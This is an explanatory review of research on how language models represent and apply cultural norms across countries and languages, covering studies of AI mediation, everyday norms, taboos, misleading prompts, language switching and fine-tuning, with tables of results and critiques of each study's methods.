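GPT-4o's buyer always gave 57 points to the refund, 16 to having the seller's review removed, 14 to keeping its own review and 13 to an apology. If a seller gives 80 points to having the buyer's review removed and 20 to avoiding a refund, the potential is 0.56. Exchanging a full refund for the removal of that review then gives the buyer at least 57 points and the seller 80. The higher the potential, the more points sellers with an AI mediator won relative to sellers with a human one. Both sides' combined points followed the same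 pattern, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The AI mediator also proposed trade-offs more often, after 38 per cent of the messages it could respond to, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. It made detailed offers, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for the postage. The human mediators' suggestions were vaguer, for instance that both sides would have to compromise.

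Proposing terms so readily is one style of mediation. Some mediators prefer to help the parties talk and leave the solution to them. The American sellers seem to have responded well to the first style, but Hale and Gratch did not test it anywhere else. They warn that language models may reflect too Western a perspective, and that using them to mediate between cultures could worsen outcomes.

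## Do models lack knowledge of other cultures' norms, or fail to use it?

If a model advises an employee in Bangkok to criticise a colleague's plan openly, it may not know that people in Thailand usually avoid direct criticism, or it may know this and not apply it. A developer would need better data to fix the first problem, but different prompts or training to fix the second. CC-MEDIATION, for example, claims that models know mediation strategies they do not use.

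### Everyday norms in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tests whether models know how norms differ between societies. Its human data come from a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024. The survey combined 15 behaviours, such as kissing, arguing and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations, such as a party or a restaurant, to make 150 scenarios. People rated these scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

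The researchers named a society and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating that people there would give each scenario. All four are older than the leading models of December 2026. Each model gave five estimates for every combination of society and scenario, and the researchers averaged them.

A model can misjudge the size of the differences between societies, or it can misjudge which societies are stricter. Suppose a survey found these average ratings for one scenario in four societies, and two imaginary models tried to estimate them:

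| Society | Survey | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

Model 1 puts the societies in the right order, so its correlation with the survey is 1, but the differences it predicts between them are 0.4 times as large as the real ones. Model 2 gets the size of the differences exactly right, but its correlation is only 0.2. A visitor relying on Model 2 would expect people in society B to be the most tolerant of the four, when they actually disapprove.

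The real models made both errors. In the table below, the first two columns show results averaged over all scenarios. The last column shows how well each model could tell which scenarios were more acceptable than others within the same society.

| Model | Size of differences between societies (1 = correct) | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
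| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

Correcting for random error in the survey and the models' answers raised the correlations across societies only to between 0.26 and 0.40. Even with random error removed from the survey, the differences between societies in the models' answers were about half the real size. Eriksson and colleagues first noticed these small differences in GPT-5's answers, then registered a prediction that the other three models' differences would also be too small.

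Within a society, the models spread their ratings over the scenarios more widely than people did, so they did not simply prefer moderate numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest average error within societies but the lowest correlation across them, so a model that does well on a test in one country may still have little knowledge of how countries differ.

The survey's samples were not representative, and about 70 per cent of respondents were students. However, the students' averages were almost the same as everyone's, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. On belief in God and two other values, the survey's country averages also matched those of representative surveys fairly well (correlations of 0.73 to 0.85). The sampling is therefore unlikely to explain most of the models' errors.

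Models made smaller errors for more developed countries, but most of this link disappeared after the researchers accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios. The link is therefore weak evidence that models know more about rich countries.

### Which behaviours the models judged best

The models were best at judging where people accept kissing and flirting. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other models.

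Behaviours that often occur in disputes were among the harder ones for GPT-5 to predict. The correlation was 0.23 for shouting in anger, 0.16 for arguing and 0.12 for bargaining. GPT-5 was therefore poor at identifying where people are more tolerant of arguing, which an adviser on conflict would need to know. These figures average over ten everyday situations, so they may not apply to arguments with a manager.

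Eriksson and colleagues found that the models were more accurate on behaviours that people object to as vulgar. Respondents chose what someone who disapproved of a scenario would consider its main problem, such as vulgarity or a lack of consideration. Across the 15 behaviours, the share who chose vulgarity correlated at 0.88 with the models' accuracy. This may be because people write more openly about cultural differences in kissing or swearing than in ordinary talk, but with only 15 behaviours, the explanation is tentative.

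### What local languages added

The survey had used local languages, but the models received English prompts, so the researchers repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the language of each society's questionnaire. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the differences between societies moved closer to their real size but remained too small in every model.

Larger estimated differences were not always more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates doubled from 0.41 to 0.82 of the real size, but the correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. The researchers also asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Using each country's own language made the estimated differences fit the survey better in two models but not in the other two.

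Algeria and Saudi Arabia are useful to compare because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries, whether prompted in English or in Arabic. A prompt in Arabic may steer a model toward the Arab world, but it does not specify which Arab country the user means.

### Answers with no society named

Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate the scenarios with no society specified, which shows their defaults. They compared these ratings with each model's estimates for all 90 societies. Three models' default ratings were closest to their estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest matches.

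Depending on the model, between 3 and 23 other societies gave survey answers closer to the default ratings than Americans' answers were. The default therefore resembles the models' portrayal of Americans more than it resembles Americans' actual answers. This supports the label "American" more strongly than the results on the Inglehart-Welzel map did, but only as a description of how the models portray Americans.

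The match with the United States is also less striking because the models give similar estimates for all societies. The default ratings were 0.11 to 0.20 points from the estimates for the United States, and only 0.19 to 0.30 points from the average estimate for all 90 societies.

### What the everyday norms study cannot decide

A model could underestimate cultural differences because it has little information about particular societies, because the prompt does not bring out the information it has, or because it is bad at turning that information into a number. Eriksson and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish between these causes.

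Results improved when models were prompted in local languages, which suggests that they have some knowledge they don't use when prompted in English. For Algeria and Saudi Arabia, the models seem more likely to lack the information, since prompting in Arabic did not help. But a model might still contain information about the difference that doesn't show up in its answers on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

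It is also unclear whether more reasoning would help. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before giving their estimates, while GPT-5.4 did not and Claude Opus 4.6 ran with extended reasoning switched off. The two that reasoned had slightly higher correlations, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to reasoning. To distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it, researchers need to test separately whether a model has the knowledge and whether it acts on it.

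### Recognising the user's country but using the wrong units

In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested this with units of measurement, which have a standard in each country. They created 4,992 conversations with users from ten countries, most of which end with a question about a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price shown in a picture. For example, a user mentions buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac, then asks what temperature it shows. The thermometer has both Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, and a model that uses the clue should answer in Celsius.

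In a separate test, the researchers asked the models which country the user came from. They tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.2 11B, two sizes of Qwen3-VL and three of Gemma 4, all smaller or older than the leading models of December 2026. The best model in each family identified the country about 80 per cent of the time with one clue and almost always with two. The models' choice of units improved much more slowly as clues were added, although the researchers had instructed them to adapt the answer to the user's cultural background.

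The clues were clear enough for people who had lived in these countries to use. When they answered in the chatbot's place, they chose the expected units 91 per cent of the time.

In the clearest case of unused knowledge in these studies, models did much better when the prompt told them to work out the user's background before answering. With this instruction, the best models chose the right units about as often as they identified the right country. They must therefore have known both the user's country and its units, but failed to connect the two without it.

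Smaller models still chose the wrong units fairly often after the instruction. Llama also did poorly when users stated their country outright, so it may not have linked countries to their units at all.

Without clues to the user's country, models often declined to guess it, and those that did guess mostly chose the United States. Yet they usually answered in metric units while giving prices in dollars, a combination that does not match any one country. Some kept using dollars in other languages. In conversations translated into Korean, French and Portuguese, with no other clues, Qwen3-VL 32B gave the price in US dollars 29 per cent of the time.

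Miao and colleagues chose units of measurement because questions about them have correct answers, but this limits what the results show about norms. Almost everyone in France uses Celsius, while opinions there differ on how to contradict a manager. It may therefore be reasonable for a model to avoid assuming a user's manners from the name of a shop.

### Taboos that models recognise and still break

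*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same gap in social norms. The paper collects 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One is giving a green hat to a Chinese man, which implies that his wife is unfaithful.

For each taboo, they asked direct questions, such as whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat. They also wrote questions that seemed harmless but would lead a model that overlooked the taboo to break it. An example would be a request for help wrapping a green hat for a friend in Beijing. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were offensive, and its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators.

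The table shows the results in English for two older, small models.

| Result | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the taboo and respected it | 27.2% | 28.9% |
| Recognised the taboo but broke it | 68.2% | 63.2% |
| Did not recognise the taboo and broke it | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| Did not recognise the taboo but gave a safe answer | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Missing knowledge seems to explain very few of the violations, but these figures probably overstate what the models knew. GPT-4o mini counts as recognising about 95 per cent of the taboos, yet it answered only 76.1 per cent of the direct questions correctly. There were more than three direct questions per taboo, so one correct answer may have been enough for a taboo to count as recognised. The model also wrongly objected to about a fifth of harmless customs, such as giving a green hat to someone in Saudi Arabia, so some of its correct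 answers may reflect general caution rather than knowledge.

GPT-4o mini broke 71.5 per cent of the taboos. Even if it knew only 76.1 per cent of them, the figure from a stricter count, it must have broken at least 47.6 per cent despite knowing them, because the two figures add up to 147.6 per cent.

Other results from He and colleagues suggest that models do lack some knowledge. Three models they compared answered fewer direct questions correctly about Orthodox Europe and West and South Asia than about English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. But better knowledge did not ensure better behaviour. When asked in English, GPT-4o mini tended to break more taboos from cultures close to the English-speaking world than from distant ones (the correlation between cultural distance and violations was −0.47), possibly because it is more cautious when a question mentions an unfamiliar country.

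### When the prompt contradicts what a model knows

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) looked for unused knowledge inside the models. Its benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios based on descriptions of 75 countries in the Cultural Atlas, a reference website. In one, a colleague in Thailand presents a plan with several mistakes, and the question is how to give feedback. According to the Atlas, people there generally avoid criticising others directly, so the correct advice is to point out the mistakes indirectly.

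The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B, all much smaller than the leading models of December 2026. Each model either chose between two actions or gave advice in its own words. Two LLM judges compared the advice with the Atlas. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of correct choices, and the second is the share of advice that matched the Atlas.

| Information in the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
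|---|---|---|---|
| No country or norm | 69.9% / 43.7% | 77.8% / 40.4% | 75.9% / 51.9% |
| Country | 75.6% / 58.2% | 83.7% / 63.2% | 87.3% / 74.5% |
| Country and true norm | 93.4% / 92.6% | 98.1% / 93.1% | 98.3% / 95.5% |
| Country and false norm | 36.0% / 17.6% | 29.1% / 16.2% | 44.0% / 42.9% |

Arif and colleagues conclude that models often recognise the right behaviour without recommending it, based on the finding that models did better at choosing between options than at giving free advice when the prompt named only the country. This gap is weak evidence of unused knowledge, because guessing can also produce correct choices. A model that knew the norm in half of the scenarios and guessed between two options in the rest would choose correctly 75 per cent of the time, about as often as Llama did.

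When the prompt stated both the country and its true norm, the models almost always gave correct advice, so they could apply a norm when it was supplied.

The models' default advice again fit English-speaking countries better. When no country was named, it matched the Atlas 22 to 26 percentage points more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points.

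The default also affected whether models accepted a true norm. When users from other countries described a norm that differed from the default but did not name their country, the models followed it 61 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 88 to 92 per cent when users named the country.

The strongest evidence that models fail to use what they know comes from prompts containing a false norm, such as a statement that people in Thailand generally criticise others directly. To test whether the correct answer was still available, the researchers blocked Llama and Gemma from using the false sentence when generating advice. Qwen's design did not allow this, so they overwrote its internal representation of the sentence instead. The table shows how often the advice matched the Atlas, grouped by whether the model had given correct advice when the prompt named only the country.

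| Advice with the country alone | False norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | left in place | 25.5% | 17.6% | 53.3% |
| Correct | blocked or overwritten | 88.9% | 85.7% | 93.4% |
| Incorrect | left in place | 7.3% | 7.0% | 27.1% |
| Incorrect | blocked or overwritten | 13.9% | 25.8% | 22.9% |

Removing the false norm usually restored correct advice in cases where the model had given it before, so the model seems to have had the knowledge but failed to use it. In the other cases, removing the norm helped little or not at all, so the model seems to have lacked the information.

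The recovery is partly expected, because hiding the false norm from a model leaves nearly the same prompt that it answered correctly before. More importantly, one sentence easily made the models abandon correct advice they were able to give. In most of these cases, they did not compare the claim with their knowledge of the country.

The accuracy of the models' advice depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false norm. When the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, only 5 to 7.5 per cent of the advice was correct. When the user expressed doubt about the norm, the figure rose to 43.2 per cent for Llama, 59.5 per cent for Gemma and 91.0 per cent for Qwen. A model that looks up local customs on the web could therefore repeat errors from an outdated travel guide, even if it would have given better advice without the guide.

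Models are sometimes right to follow the user, though. The Atlas describes what is common in a country, and someone who says that people in their Bangkok office criticise each other openly may be right. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to resist false norms could dismiss a person who describes a real custom of their own community.

Missing knowledge is still a substantial problem. When the models were given only the country, between a quarter and two-fifths of their free advice did not fully match the Atlas. Some of that advice included the right behaviour as one of several options, so the models did not always lack the information. But even after the researchers trained the models on correct answers for other scenarios, none gave correct advice more than 79 per cent of the time when given only the country.

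### When general ideas of right and wrong interfere

A model may also have information about a culture but misjudge one of its norms because the norm conflicts with what the model treats as right in general. In *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2025) tested this idea on 12 models. They used two ethics datasets to find patterns in the models' internal representations that separate right from wrong. They then compared these patterns with how the models represented norms from two cultural benchmarks covering 75 countries.

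The models' errors on culturally distinctive norms correlated significantly with how the models represented those norms on this scale of right and wrong. For instance, a model that strongly associates frankness with doing right might wrongly infer that people in Thailand expect frank criticism.

Models might make more errors about norms that conflict with what they represent as right because they both know less about unfamiliar norms and represent them differently. Ramezani and Xu therefore also changed the representations directly. When they moved the representations of cultural norms closer to what the model represented as right, its judgements about cultures improved, which suggests that the conflict causes some of the errors. This result would be weaker evidence that models have knowledge they don't use if the change itself gave the model a hint about which norms people accept.

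The conflict tended to be stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and it particularly limited how well models adapted to non-Western and low-income regions. If this explanation is right, giving a model more facts about Thai etiquette would not fully solve the problem, because the model could still treat indirect criticism as slightly dishonest.

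## Does naming the country or changing the language correct the default?

A user who finds a model's advice out of place can name the country the advice is for, or ask again in that country's language. Developers can easily automate either step. Both change a model's answers, but the new answers are not always closer to what people in that country think.

### Naming the country in survey questions

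Tao and colleagues tested cultural prompting on the five OpenAI models they had placed on the Inglehart-Welzel map. For each of 107 countries and territories, they told the model that it was an average human being born and living there, then asked the ten map questions again. For GPT-4o, the average distance between the model's answers and a country's real position fell from 2.42 to 1.57 map units. GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo improved by slightly more, and the older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5-turbo by less. The remaining 1.57 units are about the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay's position.

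The averages hide large differences between countries. When the prompt named Jordan, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. Its default answers were already close to Finland's, and telling it to answer as a Finn raised the distance from 0.20 to 2.43. The match also became much worse for Switzerland, Luxembourg, Andorra and Taiwan. Naming the country improved GPT-4o's match for 71 per cent of countries and GPT-4-turbo's for 81 per cent.

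The gains were smaller on Hofstede's questionnaire, which Luther and Brown used with six countries. Naming the country reduced the total distance from the published scores by 6 per cent for GPT-4, 11 per cent for Claude Opus 4, 24 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1 and 25 per cent for Mistral Large. Luther and Brown report higher figures, up to 33 per cent for Mistral Large, because they divide each improvement by the total distance after the country was named, not before.

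### Four levels of context

Arora and colleagues tested in September 2026 whether naming a place changes a model's choices about daily life. They used the 304 questions on food, family and leisure, in which British and American options had made up about 35 per cent of default choices. One question is what people usually have for breakfast, and the options are eggs (United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (United Kingdom). The model does not see the place labels.

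They asked each question with four levels of context:

- no context, which shows the default
- the user's location, such as West Java
- the location and a statement that the user wants "a locally appropriate, familiar realistic choice"
- a one-line fact about each of the four options, but no location

At the second and third levels, the user's location rotated through the four cultures in each question. The table shows how often the models chose the option matching that location. Random guessing would give 25 per cent.

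| Model | Location only | Location and request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 46.7% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.5% | 49.6% |

Naming the location clearly helped, and the explicit request helped further, but even the best models missed the local option a third of the time. A weak default is not necessarily easy to change. GPT-5.4 Nano spread its default choices more evenly across cultures than most other models did, but it was the hardest to steer.

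Some of the wrong answers may come from the answer choices. A model that suggests eggs to someone in West Java gets the breakfast question wrong, though people there eat eggs too. Porridge, the supposedly West Javanese answer, is also a typical British breakfast.

### Did the gap between cultures widen?

Arora and colleagues conclude that prompting makes models less fair, because it mostly helps cultures that they already favour. Their measure compares four cultures with plenty of text online and three with little:

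gap = average for the UK, US, South Korea and China − average for Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam

Claude Haiku 4.5's reported gap was 0.110 by default and 0.180 with the location and the request, an increase of 0.070. The reported gap grew in all six models, with increases ranging from 0.037 for Llama to 0.085 for Gemma.

However, the two figures seem to use different units. The default gap is a difference in shares, which add up to 1 over the twelve cultures. The later gap, 0.180, is too large to be a difference in shares and fits a difference in compliance rates much better. Each culture took a turn as the user's location, so a model that always complied would choose all of them equally often and have a gap in shares of zero. Haiku complied 64 per cent of the time, so its gap in shares should have shrunk.

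The default gap can be converted to roughly the same unit by multiplying it by three. Each question has four options, so the average culture's option is chosen 25 per cent of the times it is offered, three times the average share of 8.3 per cent. Haiku's default gap of 0.110 therefore means that it chose the favoured cultures' options about 33 percentage points more often when they were offered. When the prompt included the location and the request, the difference was 18 points. If this reading is right, prompting narrowed Haiku's gap by nearly half and narrowed the other five models' gaps too.

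By this calculation, people in northern Nigeria gain a lot from naming their location. Averaged over the six models, their local option would win about 9 per cent of the time by default and 41 per cent of the time with the location and the request. They would still be worse served than people from the other cultures, whose options won 62 per cent of the time on average.

The facts at the fourth level hardly changed the choices, but no level combined a location with the relevant fact. That combination might have worked best, because in the CultureLens test by Arif and colleagues, models given both a country and its true norm gave correct advice more than 90 per cent of the time. The DiSCo questions also barely cover danger, authority or disputes, so a model that suggests the right breakfast for Addis Ababa may still give wrong advice about how an employee there should contradict a manager.

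### Why a stated country can produce a stereotype

An instruction to answer as an average Chinese person contains no information about China, so the model has to rely on what its training text associates with Chinese people. Much of that text probably comes from writers who compare China with other countries. These writers dwell on the differences, so the model may exaggerate them.

In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) had six models complete Hofstede's questionnaire 20 times as an average person, as an average person from the United States and as one from China, in both English and Chinese. The table shows the difference between the American and Chinese scores for the English prompts. Taking the difference cancels the arbitrary constant.

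| Source of scores | Power distance: China minus US | Individualism: US minus China |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's published scores | 40 | 71 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −4 | 46 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 made the difference in power distance between the two countries about twice as large as it is in Hofstede's data. If their advice followed the same pattern, they would tell an employee in Shanghai to be more deferential than people there expect. GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3 hardly distinguished the two countries on power distance. All six models are older than the leading models of December 2026.

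Models underestimated the differences in everyday behaviour that Eriksson and colleagues asked about, so they do not exaggerate every difference. This may be because books on management and culture often discuss hierarchy in China, while few people write about where it is acceptable to read a newspaper.

Even an accurate national average can mislead, because the person asking may differ from it. Chinese workers vary in how readily they accept unequal power, and nationality doesn't indicate whether someone works for a ministry or a start-up. The prompts in these survey studies also tell the model to answer as a person from a given country, whereas DiSCo gives the user's location and asks for a suitable answer. None of these studies compared the two kinds of prompt on the same questions.

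### Do models change culture when they change language?

People sometimes answer a survey differently depending on its language, and *Implicit bias in digital health* suggests that a prompt's language could similarly activate different parts of a model's training data. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, tested this in Chinese and English with GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They collected 100 answers per language for each test.

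One group of tests measured whether a model put the individual or the group first. In one, the model chose between pairs of circles to represent a person's relationship with family or colleagues. In Chinese, both models chose circles with more overlap, which indicates closer ties. They also agreed more with statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group".

In tests of reasoning style, the models were more likely in Chinese to explain people's behaviour by their situation than by their personality. They were also more likely to reject logically valid but absurd arguments, such as one concluding that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants.

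The language also affected which insurance slogan GPT-4 recommended. It tended to prefer one about "your family's future" when asked in Chinese and one about "your peace of mind" when asked in English. When the researchers told the models in English to answer as an average person born and living in China, the answers became similar to those in Chinese. The researchers described the effects as medium to large by the standards of behavioural science (Dolan, 2026, *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*).

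In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) object that this evidence comes from two models and only 4 to 12 questions per test. Asking the same question 100 times shows how consistently a model answers it, but not how it would answer other questions. They ran similar tests, with 30 to 60 questions each, on four American models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4) and four Chinese ones (Qwen3 30B, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and ERNIE 4.5).

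They found no overall effect of language in any of their four main experiments. A few models gave different answers in the two languages, but not in a consistent direction. When explaining people's behaviour, for example, Qwen scored 0.57 points higher in Chinese on a seven-point scale, while GPT and ERNIE scored slightly lower. In a small extra test with the overlapping circles, only ERNIE's choices depended on the language.

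The reply is weaker than it looks because its prompts may have suppressed the difference between languages. In a sample prompt, the models were told not to assume anything about cultural background and to give a neutral rating if the scenario lacked detail. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, the models answered as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that this role makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so little difference would remain. In another experiment, Sun and Wang replaced Lu and colleagues' questions about loyalty to a group with questions about whether a situation would improve. They had to write new questions because the originals had not been released.

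Lu and colleagues' result is therefore credible for two old models on a small set of questions. The reply shows that the result does not extend to every model and task, but it does not show that language has no effect. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, ChatGPT-4o rated how likely it was to recommend a therapist for a friend with signs of depression. Its average rating was 81 out of 100 in English and 72 in Chinese. Whether the friend was in China or the United States had no significant effect.

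### Does the local language bring answers closer to local people?

Changing the language can change a model's answers without making them more typical of the people who speak it. On authority, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* found that switching from English to Chinese without naming a country raised power distance by 82 points for GPT-4.1, 29 for GPT-4o and 7 for DeepSeek V3. The same switch lowered it by 58 points for GPT-4, 13 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 12 for GPT-5. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) also found that the direction varied by model. In Chinese, power distance was lower for the GPT and DeepSeek models tested, higher for Llama and almost unchanged for Qwen.

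The next table uses Luther and Brown's totals for all six models to compare the two remedies. It shows the average distance between the models' scores and China's published scores on each of Hofstede's dimensions.

| Prompt | Average distance from China |
|---|---|
| English, no country | 37.5 |
| Chinese, no country | 31.8 |
| Chinese, as a person from China | 29.4 |
| English, as a person from China | 26.3 |

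Naming China in English worked better on average than writing in Chinese, and doing both brought no further improvement. In all four cases, the models' answers were farther from China than their default English answers were from the United States (18.2). Unlike the differences in the previous table, these distances depend on the arbitrary constants, so small gaps between them mean little.

The averages do not apply to every model. GPT-4.1's scores were closest to China's when the prompt was in Chinese and named no country. When DeepSeek V3 answered in Chinese as a person from China, its scores were closer to those of the United States than in any other combination of model and prompt in the study.

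Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested many more languages, but only on GPT-4o mini. They asked the model whether various acts can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), using questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They asked the questions in the languages used to survey each country, without naming the country. Where a survey had used several languages, they weighted the model's answers by how many people had answered in each.

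The model's answers varied substantially between languages, but they still best matched those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also showed smaller differences between Western and non-Western countries than the surveys did.

Using the local language had little effect on some norms and exaggerated the differences between countries on others. In almost every language, the model condemned taking bribes, cheating on taxes, dodging fares and claiming benefits without entitlement, and did so more strongly than people did. Its answers on abortion, divorce, homosexuality and similar questions stayed close to the range found in Western countries in all languages. Its answers on political violence, however, differed more between countries than people's answers did.

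Newer models show similar inconsistencies. In March 2026, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two related models rate how positive various things are for society in four languages, and the ratings still varied between languages. Both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated homosexuality relatively highly in Chinese, which would be surprising if they were adopting the views of most Chinese speakers. The test covered few topics, and some of the variation may come from translation. Using local languages did help in the everyday norms study by Eriksson and colleagues, but only slightly.

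### How Claude's answers differ between languages

Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) instead examines 309,815 real conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a conflict with a friend. The sample covers 20 languages and three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7), all older than Anthropic's leading model in December 2026.

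A Claude model checked each conversation for 339 values, such as honesty or encouragement. The researchers used a statistical method to find values that tend to occur together and arranged them along four axes. One runs from warmth to rigour, and another from deference to caution. Deference here means deferring to the user's wishes, not to authority, and caution includes warning about risks. The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, so that differences in what people asked for would not appear as differences in Claude.

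Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour, polite language and praise for the user's ideas. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, where Claude more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

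Claude was also most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic, although caution and deference varied less between languages than warmth and rigour did. An Arabic speaker who describes a risky plan might therefore get a weaker warning than an English speaker would, but Anthropic did not test this directly.

The four axes capture only about 15 per cent of the variation in the values Claude expressed. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out that the model labels some languages differently. The study has no human benchmark, so it cannot show whether Arabic speakers want a warmer answer. Anthropic does not know what causes the differences or how many of them are desirable. They could reflect each language's conversational norms, or training that works less well in languages with less data.

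### What users and developers can expect

For people whose norms are far from the default, naming the country works better than changing the language. Someone in Jordan or northern Nigeria will probably get a more suitable answer, though often still not one that reflects local norms, while someone in Finland or Switzerland may get a worse one. Automatically adding each user's country to GPT-4o's prompts would have failed to improve its survey answers for 29 per cent of countries, so the countries that a model already matches well are worth testing.

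The wording of the prompt also matters. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* recommends that companies expanding into China ask a model to take the role of an average person living there. This could give a company a rough idea of how Chinese customers differ from American ones but, judging by GPT-5's scores, could also exaggerate the difference. For personal advice, describing the situation is likely to work better than naming a nationality. An employee in Bangkok could write that their manager welcomes criticism in private but not in meetings, which gives the model a norm to apply, so it doesn't have to infer one from the employee's nationality.

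Changing the language has less predictable effects than naming the country. It may make the answer warmer, blunter or more cautious, but it won't necessarily bring in local norms. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* varied both the language and the country label and found that advice was most individualist in English with no country named. This does not show that the other answers suited local people better. A language also cannot identify a country when many countries share it, so a developer who relies on English to infer a user's country would fail to identify most users in Nigeria and Singapore.

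## Can training or changes inside the model correct the default?

A prompt that names a country works only in the conversation where someone writes it, and users have to know they need it. Developers can instead train the model further, alter its internal numbers while it runs, build a separate model for a region, or combine several culturally tuned models. Most experiments with these methods used small open-weight models, because researchers need access to a model's internals.

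### Fine-tuning on preferred answers

In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to stop models from giving answers that demean a culture. They covered 11 cultures, each defined by a language, and took topics such as migration and religion from the World Values Survey. A language model without safety training wrote loaded questions on these topics, such as how immigrants devalue Arab labour markets, and seven students per culture checked the questions. GPT-4 and a guard model judged whether each answer was harmful, and four experts decided the cases where the two models disagreed.

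The training data paired each question with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Banerjee and colleagues compared two ways of learning from these pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does this and also trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. The table shows the share of harmful answers to single questions for three models that are now old.

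| Model | Questions | Before | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | same for all cultures | 17.7% | 14.7% | 3.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | specific to one culture | 72.0% | 38.7% | 2.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | same for all cultures | 36.1% | 11.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | specific to one culture | 35.0% | 14.1% | 2.2% |
| Phi 4B | same for all cultures | 9.3% | 32.6% | 3.1% |
| Phi 4B | specific to one culture | 35.6% | 56.4% | 2.4% |

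The paper's introduction reports that Mistral improved from 71.96 to 3.07 per cent, but the two figures come from different sets of questions. ORPO worked well in every row of the table, while DPO made Phi worse on both sets. After training, Mistral's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 62.0 to 61.9 per cent, and it refused harmless questions about as often as before.

The weakness is that language models supplied the preferences. In some pairs, a Llama model wrote the preferred answer and Mistral wrote the harmful one. In others, both answers were safe and GPT-4 chose between them. The tuned models therefore learned Llama's and GPT-4's standard for a respectful answer about Arabs or Bengalis, which may differ from what Arabs or Bengalis prefer. A model could pass this test and still advise an employee in Dubai to confront a manager in public.

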